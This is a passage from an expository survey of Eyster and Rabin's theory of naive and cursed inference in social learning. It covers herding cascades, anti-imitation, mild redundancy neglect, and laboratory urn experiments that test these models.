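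Naive groups can do much worse when actions are coarse. In *Naive Herding*, Eyster and Rabin give an example in which naive people nearly always become certain of state 1, whichever state is true. Only one person in 1,000 gets an informative signal. That signal is "low" 2 percent of the time in state 0 and 1 percent of the time in state 1, and otherwise it is "high". A low signal halves the odds on state 1, and a high signal multiplies them by 99/98. People choose a low, middle or high action. Someone who knows nothing takes the middle action, and a single high signal is just enough to justify the high one.

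Once somebody takes the high action, the uninformed people after her copy it, and naive observers count every copy as another high signal. After 70 copies, their odds on state 1 have doubled, so even a person with a low signal takes the high action. Low signals are so rare that this happens about 98 percent of the time when state 0 is true. Rational people realise that a long run of high actions may rest on one weak signal, so in state 0 they settle on the high action only about one time in six.

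In another variant in *Rational and Naive Herding*, only every tenth or every hundredth person is naive, and the others are either rational or ignore other people's actions. The naive people can still become certain of the wrong state, however few they are. The rational people learn the truth, but only because Eyster and Rabin assume, implausibly by their own account, that rational people know exactly who is naive.

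### Beliefs that drift, and beliefs that stay moderate

A rational observer cannot predict which way public belief will move. If she had reason to expect that later people would be more confident of state 1, she would already be more confident herself. Probability theorists call a process with this property a martingale. Naive beliefs are not a martingale, because later people will count the existing evidence again. Public belief in state 1 therefore tends to rise when it is above one half and fall when it is below.

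Suppose the first person names 60 percent and nobody after her has any private information. Rational people would all repeat 60 percent. If they are naive, the next four people name 60, 69, 84 and 96 percent in turn. An outsider who knew how they update could forecast the whole sequence from the first statement, without any information about the state.

If confidence normally grows by itself, confidence that stays level suggests that some later signals pointed the other way. Suppose four naive people in a row each say that state 1 is 90 percent likely, which is log odds of about 2.2. The first must have had a signal of +2.2. The second gave the same figure, so his signal must have been 0. The third saw two statements that add up to 4.4, or about 99 percent, so her signal must have been −2.2. The fourth saw three that add up to 6.6, so his must have been −4.4. The four signals add up to −4.4,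 so the odds are 81 to 1 that state 0 is true, even though all four people favor state 1.

Proposition 5 extends this to any range of moderate beliefs between 1/2 and 1. If enough people in a row, starting with the first, stay inside the range, the state they consider less likely is actually more likely. After the first few statements, the sum of what a naive person sees is above the top of the range, so she can stay inside it only if her own signal favours the other state by at least a fixed amount. The first few signals can favour state 1 by only a limited amount, so the contrary signals that follow eventually outweigh them. For beliefs between 90 and 99 percent, four people are enough.

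This rarely happens in practice, because naive people become certain so quickly. In *Naive Herding*, Eyster and Rabin also asked what an observer could conclude from a single late statement without knowing the earlier ones. In their simulations, the seventeenth person gives an answer between 0.05 and 0.95 about once in 43,000 lines. When that answer is above one half, state 1 is true 49 percent of the time, so an observer can learn almost nothing from a moderate opinion this late in the line.

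### When watching others does harm

Seeing what others do never makes rational people worse off on average, but it can harm naive people, depending partly on how heavily confident errors are penalized. Suppose a person's payoff is −(a − ω)^(2n), where a is the number she names, ω is the true state and n is a whole number. A higher n penalizes large errors more relative to small ones. It makes people name more cautious numbers for a given belief, but each number still reveals that belief, so the group's beliefs develop exactly as before.

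Someone who names 0 when the state is 1 loses 1, whatever n is. With the signals from the simulation, naive people end up in this position about 11 percent of the time, so their average loss in the long run is about 0.11. Someone who ignores all evidence and names 1/2 loses (1/2)^(2n), which is 0.25 if n = 1 and 0.0625 if n = 2. With n = 1, naive people therefore do better by watching others than by naming 1/2 or by relying on their own signal alone, which loses 0.17 on average. With n = 2 or more, they would do better to ignore all evidence and name 1/2.

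The harm does not depend on steep penalties when the same people keep learning. Eyster and Rabin consider three people, A, B and C, who take turns forever. Each gets a new private signal at every turn and sees everything the others do. Any of them could eventually learn the truth from their own signals alone.

A naive person in this group thinks that each of the others acts only on their own accumulated signals. The latest action of each of the other two therefore seems to her to sum up all that they know. She adds these two actions to the total of her own signals:

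L(aₜ) = L(aₜ₋₁) + L(aₜ₋₂) + her own signals so far.

A remembers her own signals and counts each of them once directly. But B and C have already taken her first signal into account, so when she adds their actions, she counts that signal again as if it were new information. Over the group's first ten turns, the weight on A's first signal is 1, 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 17, 27, 44 and 72. On the tenth turn, which is her fourth, A gives her own four signals weights of 72, 17, 4 and 1, from earliest to latest.

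These weights no longer double, because people now use only two actions at a time. Each weight is roughly the sum of the previous two, as in the Fibonacci sequence, so the weights grow by a factor that approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618. This growth is slower but still exponential, which is enough for early signals to dominate. By Proposition 6, all three people can, with positive probability, become certain of the wrong state. The proof has the same structure as that of Proposition 3. If the first signals mislead, the group stays wrong as long as no later signal falls below a limit that moves steadily further away. Each person would have learned the truth alone, so observing the others harms them in the long run.

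Eyster and Rabin mention two further cases without including the proofs. In the first, a simple financial market where prices adjust as traders arrive with private information, rational traders pool all their information, but naive traders may settle on the wrong beliefs. The second adds a slight dislike of queues to the choice between restaurants. Rational diners then learn which restaurant is better, because someone who joins a longer queue must have a reason to accept the wait. Naive diners may queue permanently for the worse one.

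### Seeing only one person

The error disappears when each person sees only the action just before hers, because the naive rule then adds one earlier statement to her own signal, as the rational rule does: L(aₜ) = L(aₜ₋₁) + L(sₜ).

The error returns when each person can see two predecessors instead of one. The next table uses the first example again, with one signal of −1 followed by five of +0.4, and shows how the sixth person's answer depends on how many predecessors each person can see.

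| Predecessors that each person sees | Sixth person's log odds | Probability of state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | 73% |
| 2 | −3.2 | 4% |
| 3 | −7.0 | 0.09% |
| All | −9.6 | 0.007% |

With two visible predecessors, the weights on early signals again grow by the golden ratio, and with three they grow by a factor of about 1.84. As people see more predecessors, the factor approaches 2 and people are more likely to become certain of the wrong state. Eyster and Rabin (2013), in *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, prove that far milder over-counting can also do lasting damage. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) applies the same naive rule to other patterns of observation and treats the line in which everyone sees all predecessors as a special case.

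Eyster and Rabin doubt that the exception matters much in practice. They find it hard to imagine people who know that they are learning from one another but can see only one other person. People more often see a summary, such as how many people chose each option, without knowing who chose first. Naive people make the same error with this summary as with the full record.

The exception also depends on everyone receiving a signal. In *Naive Herding*, Eyster and Rabin let the true state change from time to time. Each person can either buy a perfect signal of the current state or copy what she sees, and nobody can tell whether anyone else has bought one. Suppose the state has a 1 percent chance of changing each period, a wrong choice costs 1 and a signal costs 0.1. A rational first person buys a signal and the next 11 people copy her. By then, her information is likely enough to be out of date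 that the next person buys a new signal.

A naive person assumes that her predecessor bought his own signal, so she thinks his action is 99 percent likely to be right and never buys a signal herself. Everyone after the first person reasons the same way, even if they see only the previous person's action. After 100 periods the group is still repeating the first person's choice. Each member is 99 percent sure that this choice is right, but the true probability is 57 percent.

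## Laboratory choices between two options

Anderson and Holt (1997) turned the two-restaurant game into an experiment with two urns. Urn A held two balls marked a and one marked b, and urn B held two marked b and one marked a. The experimenters picked an urn at random, and six participants guessed in turn which one it was. Each participant privately saw one ball from the urn and knew all the earlier guesses. The ball's mark matched the urn's letter two times in three. Participants earned $2 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one.

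Both rational and naive observers join any run that is two guesses ahead, but real participants often did not. In *Fragility of information cascades*, Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues (2010) reanalyzed Anderson and Holt's data and found that people who should have joined a cascade that contradicted their own ball did so only 70 percent of the time. The rate was 64 percent after two identical guesses and 80 percent after five.

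The rise from 64 to 80 percent fits naive inference if people make fewer mistakes when they are surer of the answer. A naive person with a contrary ball puts the odds that the herd is right at 2 to 1 after two guesses and at 16 to 1 after five. In the standard theory of cascades, a rational person's odds stay at 2 to 1, so she should make as many mistakes after five guesses as after two.

But a rational person who knows that others sometimes follow their own ball instead of the run also becomes more confident as the run continues. If 64 percent of people with a contrary ball join a run of A guesses, and everyone with an agreeing ball does, a further A guess has a probability of 88 percent when the urn is A and 76 percent when it is B. Each further A guess therefore multiplies the odds on A by about 1.16. After five A guesses, a rational person with a contrary ball would put the odds on A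 at about 3 to 1. Guesses alone barely distinguish this person from a naive one at 16 to 1, since both should nearly always guess A.

In a second version, Anderson and Holt drew one or two more balls in public after the fourth guess. If the first four guesses were all A, a rational person who sees one public b ball and draws another herself is undecided, and a second public b ball should make her guess B. A naive person would still guess A after seeing all three b balls. In 13 cases, participants saw several balls that contradicted an established run of guesses, and the cascade collapsed in only 5. This favours naive inference, but the sample is small, and a rational person with only two balls against the run could have made either guess.

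### Paying for signals

Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory*, charged participants a small price for their signals. Only the first person should buy one. After her guess, the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of the option she chose, so a contrary signal could at most leave the second person undecided and would not improve his guess. Participants bought more signals than they should have.

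Naive inference does not explain the extra purchases. A naive second person also puts the odds at 2 to 1, and those after him are even surer of the majority's choice, so none of them has a reason to buy either. The purchases make more sense if people doubt that the earlier guesses were sensible.

To measure such doubts, Kübler and Weizsäcker used a statistical model that allows for mistakes at several levels of reasoning. A person guesses A with probability

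1/(1 + exp(−λ₁Δ)),

where Δ is the expected payoff from A minus the expected payoff from B. If λ₁ is 0, she tosses a coin, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the option that looks better to her. To work out Δ, she has to interpret other people's guesses, and for this she assumes that they respond to payoffs with sensitivity λ₂. Those people had to interpret still earlier guesses, and she supposes that they assumed a sensitivity of λ₃ when they did so. The chain continues with λ₄ and beyond.

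Particular values of λ correspond to the inference rules in this literature. If every λ is infinite, people are perfectly rational and expect others to be rational too. If λ₂ is 0, a person thinks earlier guesses are random and learns nothing from them, as a fully cursed person would. If λ₂ is large but λ₃ is 0, she thinks her predecessors used their own signals sensibly but regarded the guesses before theirs as random. She therefore treats each guess as a private signal, which is naive inference. If all the λs are equal, the result is a quantal response equilibrium, in which people make mistakes and correctly allow for the mistakes of others.

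Kübler and Weizsäcker found that participants used only short chains of reasoning and that their inferences became noisier at each higher level. Eyster and Rabin read this as support for their theory, because more participants behaved like naive observers than like any other type identifiable in the model.

A low λ₃ can come from not thinking about how others learn or from believing that others distrust the people ahead of them. That belief would have been partly right in these experiments, since many participants did stick to their own signals. The estimates also imply that participants thought others made more errors than they did, which makes people follow others too little when runs are short.

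Kübler and Weizsäcker (2005), in *Are longer cascades more stable?*, compared cascade games from several laboratories. In all of them, people were more willing to follow a bigger crowd. Naive inference predicts this pattern, but so does a rational allowance for other people's mistakes, as in the calculation above.

### Observers with better information

A stronger test needs a situation in which rational and naive observers choose differently. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues created one in Strasbourg with 96 students. In each round, nine participants in a "low line" had signals that were right two times in three, and they guessed in turn in front of everyone. Seven others in a "high line" had signals that were right four times in five. They saw the low line's guesses, but nobody saw theirs. Urn A had a prior probability of 55 percent, which removed ties. A correct guess earned 10 French francs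 and a wrong one lost 5.

With this prior, one A guess or two B guesses start a cascade in the low line. Later guesses then add no evidence, so the public evidence never outweighs a contrary signal in the high line. In a B cascade, for instance, the public odds on B are 3.3 to 1, while the high line's better signal is worth 4 to 1. A rational person in the high line therefore breaks every cascade that her signal contradicts. A naive person doubles the odds with each guess she sees, so she breaks a cascade only at the very start and follows the others against her own signal after two A guesses or three B guesses.

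People in the high line broke only about a third of the cascades that their signals contradicted. They broke at least half when one urn led by up to three guesses, but only 15 percent after five or more identical guesses. They gave up their own signals later than a purely naive person would, but a rational person in the standard theory would never have given them up.

In half of the sessions, participants also stated how likely they thought each urn was, and the experimenters paid them for accuracy. Their confidence rose with each new guess in a cascade and stayed close to what would be correct if everyone had followed their own signal, which is what a naive observer assumes. People's guesses agreed with their stated beliefs about 97 percent of the time, so carelessness does not explain the low number of breaks.

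Ziegelmeyer and colleagues fitted Kübler and Weizsäcker's model to each line.

| Sensitivity to payoffs | Low line | High line |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁: the person's own | 3.49 | 1.97 |
| λ₂: what she attributes to the people she observes | 2.52 | 5.34 |
| λ₃: what she thinks they attribute to earlier people | 1.81 | 0.86 |
| λ₄: one step further | 2.30 | 0.60 |

The last row is statistically indistinguishable from zero in both lines. Members of the low line thought their predecessors somewhat less reliable than themselves. Members of the high line thought the people they watched far more reliable than themselves, but also thought those people had learned little from others. This is close to naive inference, which in its pure form requires λ₃ to be zero. For the high line, λ₃ was indistinguishable from zero in the sessions with stated beliefs but clearly positive in the sessions without them.

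People in the high line did not lose money by ignoring their better signals. They guessed correctly 78 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent if they had all followed the rational rule. This was because people in the low line often stuck with their own signals. Only 24 percent of those with a contrary ball guessed A after a single A guess, and 64 percent did after two in a row. Because so many people guessed against the run, each guess that continued it was some evidence for A. At those rates, three A guesses in a row justify odds of about 4.3 to 1 on A, just enough to outweigh a contrary signal in the high line. A naive observer would put the odds at 9.8 to 1, and so could make the right choice with far too much confidence.

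Later experiments with unobserved participants did find the losses that Eyster and Rabin had predicted for naive observers. *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (2018) reports that people with high-quality signals followed a handful of contrary actions more often than rational inference warrants. As a result, they did worse than they would have without seeing anyone else's choices.

In *Do We Follow Private Information when We Should?*, March, Krügel and Ziegelmeyer (2012) gave unobserved participants signals of low, medium or high quality. Some relied too much on their own signals and some herded naively, but naive herding cost them much more. Participants made the best choice given how the others actually behaved 77 percent of the time when they watched people, and 84 percent when they watched computers running a fixed program. Part of the error may therefore come from uncertainty about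 how other people decide.

### Following others too little

Much of the evidence from two-option games goes against naive inference. In *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, 2007), people in lines of 20 or 40 took turns guessing which of two urns was in use, with private signals that were right five or six times in nine. Under the standard theory of cascades, nearly every line would have settled on one urn for good, but only 17 of the 206 shorter lines and 8 of the 116 longer ones did. In the rest, cascades formed, broke and formed again.

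The breaks were informative, since 84 percent of the people who broke a cascade held a contrary signal. They also helped the group, because after a wrong cascade broke, the next one was correct more than 21 percent of the time, while correct cascades gave way to wrong ones less than 6 percent of the time. Pure naive inference cannproduce this pattern, because a naive person gives her own signal no more weight than one of the guesses and so never breaks a run that is more than two guesses ahead.

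Goeree and colleagues explained the breaks with a quantal response model in which people make mistakes and also count their own signal as α signals, with α estimated at 2.46. A rival model, in which people misjudge how often others make mistakes, fitted the data much worse. When they also allowed participants to differ in sophistication, α fell to 1.81 but remained clearly above 1. In their model, public belief eventually converges to the truth because people keep using, and so revealing, their own signals.

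The best-known evidence that people follow others too little is *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010), a combined analysis of 13 experiments. For each situation, Weizsäcker estimated from the data how often a person would have been right to go against her own signal. People generally went against their signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything above 1 to 1 should have been enough. When following others was the better choice, most people did not follow them. In an earlier version of the analysis, people in these situations earned 53 percent of what they could have, only slightly more than random guessing would have earned.

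These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Few people had faced some of the situations, so luck in the draws of urns and balls affected the estimates. In four treatments, the estimates implied that first guessers, who had seen nobody else's choice, should go against their own signal. *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, 2012) repeated the analysis using the known probabilities of the urns and signals, on a dataset of 30,683 decisions that overlapped with the original by about 95 percent. The table compares the results.

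| | Original estimate | With known probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong signal at which half of people go against it | 68% | 61% |
| Share who followed others when that was the better choice | 44% | 60% |

The correction matters because the original method can find a bias where there is none. The three economists tested the original method on simulated players who understood exactly how others behaved and made only small errors. When going against their own signal was the better choice, these players did so 88 percent of the time, but the method estimated 61 percent.

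After the correction, people still relied too much on their own signals. When they should have followed others, they earned 87 percent of what the best choice would have paid, compared with 93 percent when they should have followed their own signal. In March and colleagues' single large experiment, with almost 20,000 decisions, the bias towards one's own signal almost disappeared.

### Cursed inference, overconfidence or ownership

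Economists disagree about why people underuse what others know. Many have called it overconfidence, meaning that a person thinks her own signal is stronger than it is. Eyster and Rabin think cursed inference is more plausible. In a choice between two options, either error makes a person favour her own signal, so we cannot tell the two apart from the guesses alone. But overconfidence should also affect the first person in line, who has only her own signal, while cursed inference should not.

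In Strasbourg, first guessers who drew an a ball stated an average probability of 66 percent for urn A, when the correct figure was 71. Those who drew a b ball stated 35 percent, when the correct figure was 38. The first group responded a little too weakly to their draw and the second a little too strongly, with no general sign of overconfidence. The averages are based on only 26 and 19 statements, respectively.

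Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *Not Learning from Others*, found a bias that neither explanation accounts for. Participants estimated how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red, knowing that the number was between 4 and 16. In each round they could use two sets of 1, 5 or 9 draws. In some rounds they made both sets themselves, and in others a partner made one. A red ball is equally good evidence whoever draws it, so participants' estimates should have responded as much to a partner's draws as to their own.

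| Participants | How they learned of the partner's draws | How much less they responded to them than to their own |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people in Chennai | Discussion with the partner | 54% |
| Same experiment | The experimenter told them | 87% |
| Same experiment | The experimenter told them, then discussion | 46% |
| 292 people in Chennai | They watched the partner draw | 41% |
| 4,489 people online in the UK and US | The computer showed them the draws | 17% |

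Cursed inference is unlikely to explain the results, because participants saw or were told about the draws and had no actions to interpret. Distrust cannot explain why people underused draws they had watched from the next seat. The online experiment varied whether participants saw their own or their partner's draws first, so the bias doesn't depend on seeing one's own draws last. Most participants were also unaware of the bias. Of the participants there, 77 percent said they had treated both sets of draws the same, but these people still responded 15 percent less to their partner's.

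The bias depended partly on who acted to get the information. When online participants clicked a button to produce their own draws, they responded 17 to 19 percent less to their partner's draws than to their own. When their own draws appeared on the screen without a click, the gap was 4 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

This may help explain why Goeree and colleagues found such heavy reliance on private signals, because their participants picked a ball on the screen themselves. In Strasbourg, the computer drew the ball. But counting one's own signal as 2.46 signals gives others' information about 59 percent less weight. The effect of clicking online was much smaller than that, so other causes, such as cursed inference or doubts about other people's guesses, probably contributed.

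Conlon and colleagues' experiments do not show whether people over-count repeated evidence. The partner's draws were independent of the participant's own, and the participant learned of them only once, so a naive observer and a rational one would both give them full weight.

### One person can make both errors

Eyster and Rabin point out that one person can be both cursed and naive, so people who underuse others' information may still be making naive inferences. Suppose the two urns are equally likely at first, and an observer treats each guess as an independent signal but gives it half the weight of a signal that is right two times in three. If her own signal is that accurate, it outweighs one contrary guess, balances two and is outweighed by three. A signal that is right four times in five carries twice the weight, so it outweighs three contrary guesses, balances four and is outweighed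 by five. In the standard theory, a rational person with the weaker signal would join after two guesses, and one with the stronger signal would never join. The half-weight observer therefore follows too little after a short run and too much after a long one. People in Strasbourg behaved similarly. Only 64 percent of those with weaker signals joined after two identical guesses, while 85 percent of those with stronger signals went along with runs of five or more.

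The long runs also put an upper limit on how cursed these observers could have been. In Eyster and Rabin's model of partial cursedness, others' guesses can never make a naive person with equal priors more than 1 − χ/2 sure of either option, where χ measures how cursed she is. She goes against her own signal, if it is right four times in five, only when this ceiling is above 80 percent, so χ must be below 0.4. A half-cursed person (χ = 0.5) would follow such a signal and break any herd it contradicted.

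March and colleagues found both errors in the same data, though some participants may have made one and some the other. It is harder to show that people give early signals more weight than later ones, which is the core of Eyster and Rabin's theory. All the guesses in an unbroken run are the same, so an observer's choice reveals how much the whole run persuades her but not how much weight she gives each guess. Experiments with numerical answers can separate these weights.

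Goeree and colleagues' long lines offer some indirect evidence, because observers also had to decide what to do after someone broke a run. If observers infer that the person who broke it had a contrary signal, and that the run stopped adding evidence once the cascade began, the lead falls from two signals to one. The next person with a contrary signal is then roughly undecided, however long the run was. A naive observer counts every guess in the run as a signal and subtracts only one for the break, so a long run still persuades her.

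In the 40-person lines with the better signals, cascades lasted 7.8 guesses on average, and 32 percent of people with a contrary signal followed the break. In the other three treatments, cascades averaged 2.0 to 3.3 guesses, and 56 to 67 percent of such people followed the break. The difference fits naive inference, but the treatments involved different people. A rational observer who expects others to make mistakes would also learn a little more from a longer run.

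## Why copying everyone is a mistake, even in moderation

A purely naive observer gives full weight to every action she sees, but most participants in the urn experiments gave others' actions less weight than that. This is an obvious objection to the theory of naive inference. How much it matters depends on how much copying is correct, and on what happens to a society that copies slightly more than that.

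Four people are enough to show how much copying is correct. From here on, let aₜ and sₜ stand for the log odds of person t's action and signal. Persons 2 and 3 both see person 1 but not each other, and person 4 sees all three. Pei (2021), in *Lecture 14*, works through this case. Person 1 has only her signal, so a₁ = s₁. The next two add their own signals to hers, so a₂ = s₁ + s₂ and a₃ = s₁ + s₃. If person 4 adds a₂ and a₃, she counts s₁ twice, so she has to subtract it once:

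a₄ = a₂ + a₃ − a₁ + s₄ = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄.

A naive person 4 adds all three actions and arrives at 3s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄.

Suppose person 1 puts the odds on state 1 at 5 to 1, and persons 2 and 3 each put them at 2 to 1. Persons 2 and 3 both saw only person 1's odds and still ended at 2 to 1, so each must have had a signal of 5 to 2 against state 1. The three signals together give odds of 5 × 2/5 × 2/5, or 4 to 5. If person 4 has no signal, she should think state 1 only 44 percent likely, even though everyone she sees thinks it is more likely than not. A naive person 4 would multiply 5 by 2 by 2 and be 95 percent sure of state 1.

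If person 1 had instead thought the two states equally likely, the same actions by persons 2 and 3 would justify odds of 4 to 1 on state 1. So given those actions, the more strongly person 1 believes in state 1, the less person 4 should believe in it. This is anti-imitation, which means giving an observed action negative weight to subtract information that other actions already contain.

### Who has to subtract

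In *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful* (2014), Eyster and Rabin show that anti-imitation is a normal part of rational learning. They assume that actions reveal beliefs and that everyone can work out all the useful information behind the actions she sees. Under these assumptions, someone must anti-imitate if and only if the observation network contains what they call a shield. This is a pattern in which two people have learned from the same earlier person, directly or through others, but not from each other, and a fourth person sees all three.

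| How people observe one another | What a rational person does |
|---|---|
| They act singly and see everyone before them | Copies the latest action and ignores the rest |
| They act singly and see only the person before them | Copies that action |
| They act singly and see everyone except the person just before them | Subtracts some actions, from the sixth person on |
| Two or more act in each round and see all earlier rounds | Subtracts some actions, from the third round on |

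The standard line of decision makers is thus one of the few cases in which rational people never need to anti-imitate. Even when nobody in a network anti-imitates, rational people copy very little. Eyster and Rabin prove that in such a network, a rational person copies two people only if those two have no source in common, and such pairs are rare after the first few decisions.

The subtraction has a larger effect in larger groups. *The Limits to Imitation in Rational Observational Learning* (Eyster and Rabin, 2012) gives an example in which three people act in each round and see all earlier rounds. All six people in the first two rounds say that state 1 is 90 percent likely. Each person in the second round saw three independent opinions at 9 to 1, which combine to 729 to 1. To end at 9 to 1, her own signal must have been 81 to 1 against state 1. Three such signals outweigh the first round's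 evidence, leaving odds of 729 to 1 in favour of state 0. If the first three people had said 50 percent and the next three 90 percent, the odds would have been 729 to 1 in favour of state 1.

Such reversals require an unusual run of signals. Rational people in the second round normally become much more confident than those in the first, and people in the third round then follow them. In the long run everyone learns the truth. Rational people would therefore often look to an outsider like ordinary imitators, even though they give negative weight to some of the actions they observe.

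The same logic applies to reviews and reports. In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) give the example of financial analysts who read one another's reports from the day before, so that if yesterday's reports on an asset were all excellent, a merely good report today is bad news about the asset.

When an observer can't see the shared source, she has to estimate it. Eyster and Rabin imagine a tourist who sees local people queueing outside a café, then learns that the local newspaper has given it three stars. If the review is better than she would have guessed from the queue, her opinion of the café should fall, because the locals had probably read it too and she can infer less from the queue about what they knew themselves.

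### Another reason to follow the minority

Steven Callander and Johannes Hörner described a different kind of anti-imitation in 2009. Suppose people choose between two restaurants one at a time, and each either knows for certain which is better or knows nothing. If the first person chose A and the second chose B, the second must have known that B was better. If both chose B, the second may have been copying. As Eyster and colleagues point out, the third person therefore has more reason to choose B if the first person chose A than if both chose B.

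A minority can be more persuasive than a majority. If a newcomer sees four people in restaurant A and one in restaurant B but does not know who came first, the lone diner may well be a knowledgeable local who arrived last. In a laboratory test by Brunner and Goeree, people did not follow this logic.

In Callander and Hörner's case, an earlier choice helps to show how sure the next person was. If that person had stated a probability, the earlier choice would have added nothing. In a shield, person 4 knows exactly how sure everyone is, but two of the people she sees have used the same evidence, so she must still subtract it once to avoid counting it twice.

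Observers can also need to subtract shared evidence when choices are coarse. In a second example from Eyster and Rabin, three diners at a time choose restaurant A, restaurant B or dinner at home. Each diner goes to a restaurant if her evidence favors it by at least one signal, and otherwise stays at home. In the first round, one person goes to A and two stay at home. In the second, all three stay at home. They knew that somebody had a signal for A, so each of them must have had a signal for B to cancel it. There are now three signals for B and one for A, so everyone in the third round goes to B, even though nobody has eaten there yet.

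### A small excess is enough

Redundancy neglect is any failure to allow fully for such overlap. Under Eyster and Rabin's definition, there is a number of people, N, and an excess weight, c > 0, such that whenever the N people immediately before someone all raise their log odds by x, she raises hers by at least (1 + c)x. If N is 10 and c is 1, for example, she treats her last ten predecessors as at least two independent sources. Eyster and colleagues describe it more loosely, with each person adding to her own signal a combination of earlier actions whose weights are never negative and sum to more than one.

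Whether people meet the definition depends on both how they reason and whom they see. Naive people in a line do if they see everyone before them, but not if they see only the latest person, because they then give a single action a weight of one. If two people act in each round and everyone adds up the two actions from the previous round, the weight of early signals doubles every round.

Eyster and Rabin's theorem says that a society whose members neglect redundancy has a positive probability of becoming certain of the wrong state. It assumes that the two possible states are equally likely, that actions reveal beliefs, and that private signals can be arbitrarily strong but never conclusive. Everyone after the first N people must neglect redundancy, and nobody may anti-imitate. People must also respond to their own signals, with a fixed limit, the same for everyone, on how many times they count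 them.

K can be large. Goeree and colleagues estimated that people in their urn experiment counted their own signal as 2.46 signals, which easily satisfies the condition. A society that neglects redundancy can therefore still mislearn even if its members rely heavily on their own signals.

The proof divides the line into blocks of N people. Suppose state 0 is true. With positive probability, the first two blocks receive signals for state 1, so that everyone in the first block has log odds of at least some small positive number e, and everyone in the second at least (1 + c)e. Now suppose that everyone in some later block has log odds of at least (1 + kc)e. Redundancy neglect pushes the next block up to at least (1 + c)(1 + kc)e, unless people's own signals pull them back. If no signal pulls anyone back by more than kc²e, everyone in that block still has at least

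(1 + c)(1 + kc)e − kc²e = (1 + (k + 1)c)e.

Confidence in state 1 therefore keeps rising, and it takes an increasingly strong contrary signal to stop it. Very strong signals are rare enough that, with positive probability, none arrives in time. Eyster and Rabin used the same argument earlier for purely naive people, whose confidence grows much faster.

### How often would mild neglect mislead?

The theorem says only that the probability of mislearning is above zero. A simple rule shows how large it might be. Suppose that each person sees only the latest action and gives it a weight of 1 + c:

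aₜ = (1 + c)aₜ₋₁ + sₜ.

Each signal then has 1 + c times the weight of the next one. If the log odds of the signals are normally distributed, the line's final verdict is only as reliable as (2 + c)/c signals pooled with equal weights, however long the line is. The last two columns of the table show how often people in such a line become certain of the wrong state when signals point to the true state 76 or 59 percent of the time.

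| Excess weight c | Weight of the first signal for the 50th person | Equivalent number of pooled signals | Wrong with 76 percent signals | Wrong with 59 percent signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.6 | 201 | almost never | 0.08% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 41 | 0.0003% | 8% |
| 0.10 | 107 | 21 | 0.06% | 15% |
| 0.50 | 425 million | 5 | 6% | 31% |
| 1.00 | 563 trillion | 3 | 11% | 35% |

An excess weight of 1 gives the signals the same relative weights as naive inference in a line where everyone sees everyone. With an excess weight of 0.1, about one line in 1,700 goes wrong with the better signals, and almost one in six with the weaker signals. In both cases, the members eventually become certain, whether they are right or wrong.

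The objection that pure naivety is too extreme is therefore partly right. Mild neglect is enough for a society to become certain of something false, but estimates of how often herds are wrong, such as 11 percent, depend on how severe the neglect is.

The theorem also assumes that everyone after the first N people neglects redundancy. Eyster and Rabin conjecture that it is enough for people to do so on average. The rule above supports this in a simple case. If nine people in ten give the latest action a weight of one and the tenth gives it a weight of two, the influence of early signals still doubles every ten people. If one of the nine gave it a weight of one half instead, the two errors would cancel and the group would learn the truth.

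### Doctors who see prescriptions but not results

An example in the same paper shows that mislearning can also be very likely. Doctors treating a disease choose from an endless supply of possible medicines. A good medicine cures 20 percent of patients and a bad one 10 percent. Doctors see what earlier doctors prescribed but not whether the patients recovered.

The first doctor to cure a patient should keep using that medicine until six later patients have failed to recover. Doctors after her should use the same limit, because those who carried on with the medicine were mostly copying. Suppose half the doctors with patients have only one, a quarter have two, and so on. A bad medicine that never cures anyone again will then pass through 63 doctors on average before one has enough failures to reject it, and 31 of the 63 will have given it to two or more patients. A rational doctor who sees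 this should still give up the medicine after six failures of her own.

Now suppose a doctor takes each of those 31 colleagues' repeated use of the medicine as evidence of one recovery. A recovery doubles the odds that the medicine is good, while a failure reduces them by only one ninth. She would have to see 183 failures before giving it up. Even if she divided the odds from her colleagues' evidence by 1,000, she would have to see 124.

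Eyster and Rabin show that as the number of patients per doctor shrinks, such doctors become almost certain to keep the first medicine that coincides with a recovery. This holds for any fixed discount, however large. If one medicine in ten is good, the first apparent success comes from a bad one 82 percent of the time.

Their historical example is mercury, the leading treatment for syphilis from the sixteenth century to the early twentieth. They consider it very unlikely that its benefits outweighed its harms, but admit that this is surprisingly hard to prove. Its long use also doesn't show why doctors kept prescribing it, so the example makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't test it.

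### Societies of naive, cursed and rational people

Real groups probably contain people who reason differently. Eyster and Rabin proved that even a small naive minority can become certain of the wrong state.

Suppose that every tenth person in a line is naive and the rest are fully cursed. A naive person reads the cursed people correctly, since each of them acts on a private signal. But she also treats the action of each earlier naive person as a private signal, when it already includes all the signals before it. The weight on those earlier signals therefore doubles from one naive person to the next.

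The naive members still do better than they would in an entirely naive society, because they begin with nine independent signals instead of one. Their final conclusion is about as reliable as one based on 29 pooled signals. With the 59 percent signals from the table, they become certain of the wrong state about 11 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent if everyone is naive.

Fully cursed people also help rational ones. In the two-restaurant game, they always follow their own signals, so rational observers who know which people are fully cursed can keep learning from them until they know which restaurant is better.

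### People who are partly cursed and partly naive

A person can also give others too little weight and still neglect redundancy, like the half-weight observer who fitted the Strasbourg results. If she sees everyone before her and counts each action at half strength, her weights on three predecessors sum to 1.5. In a line of such people, each signal has 1.5 times the weight of the next, as in the table's row for c = 0.5. With the better signals, about 6 percent of these lines end with people certain of the wrong state, roughly half the rate for fully naive people.

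In Eyster and Rabin's own model of partial cursedness, confidence instead has an upper limit of 1 − χ/2, where χ is the degree of cursedness. They show that public belief in the false state can approach this limit when people choose between two actions and their signals have unlimited strength. This can happen when χ is less than twice the median signal in the true state, where signals are measured as probabilities of the false state.

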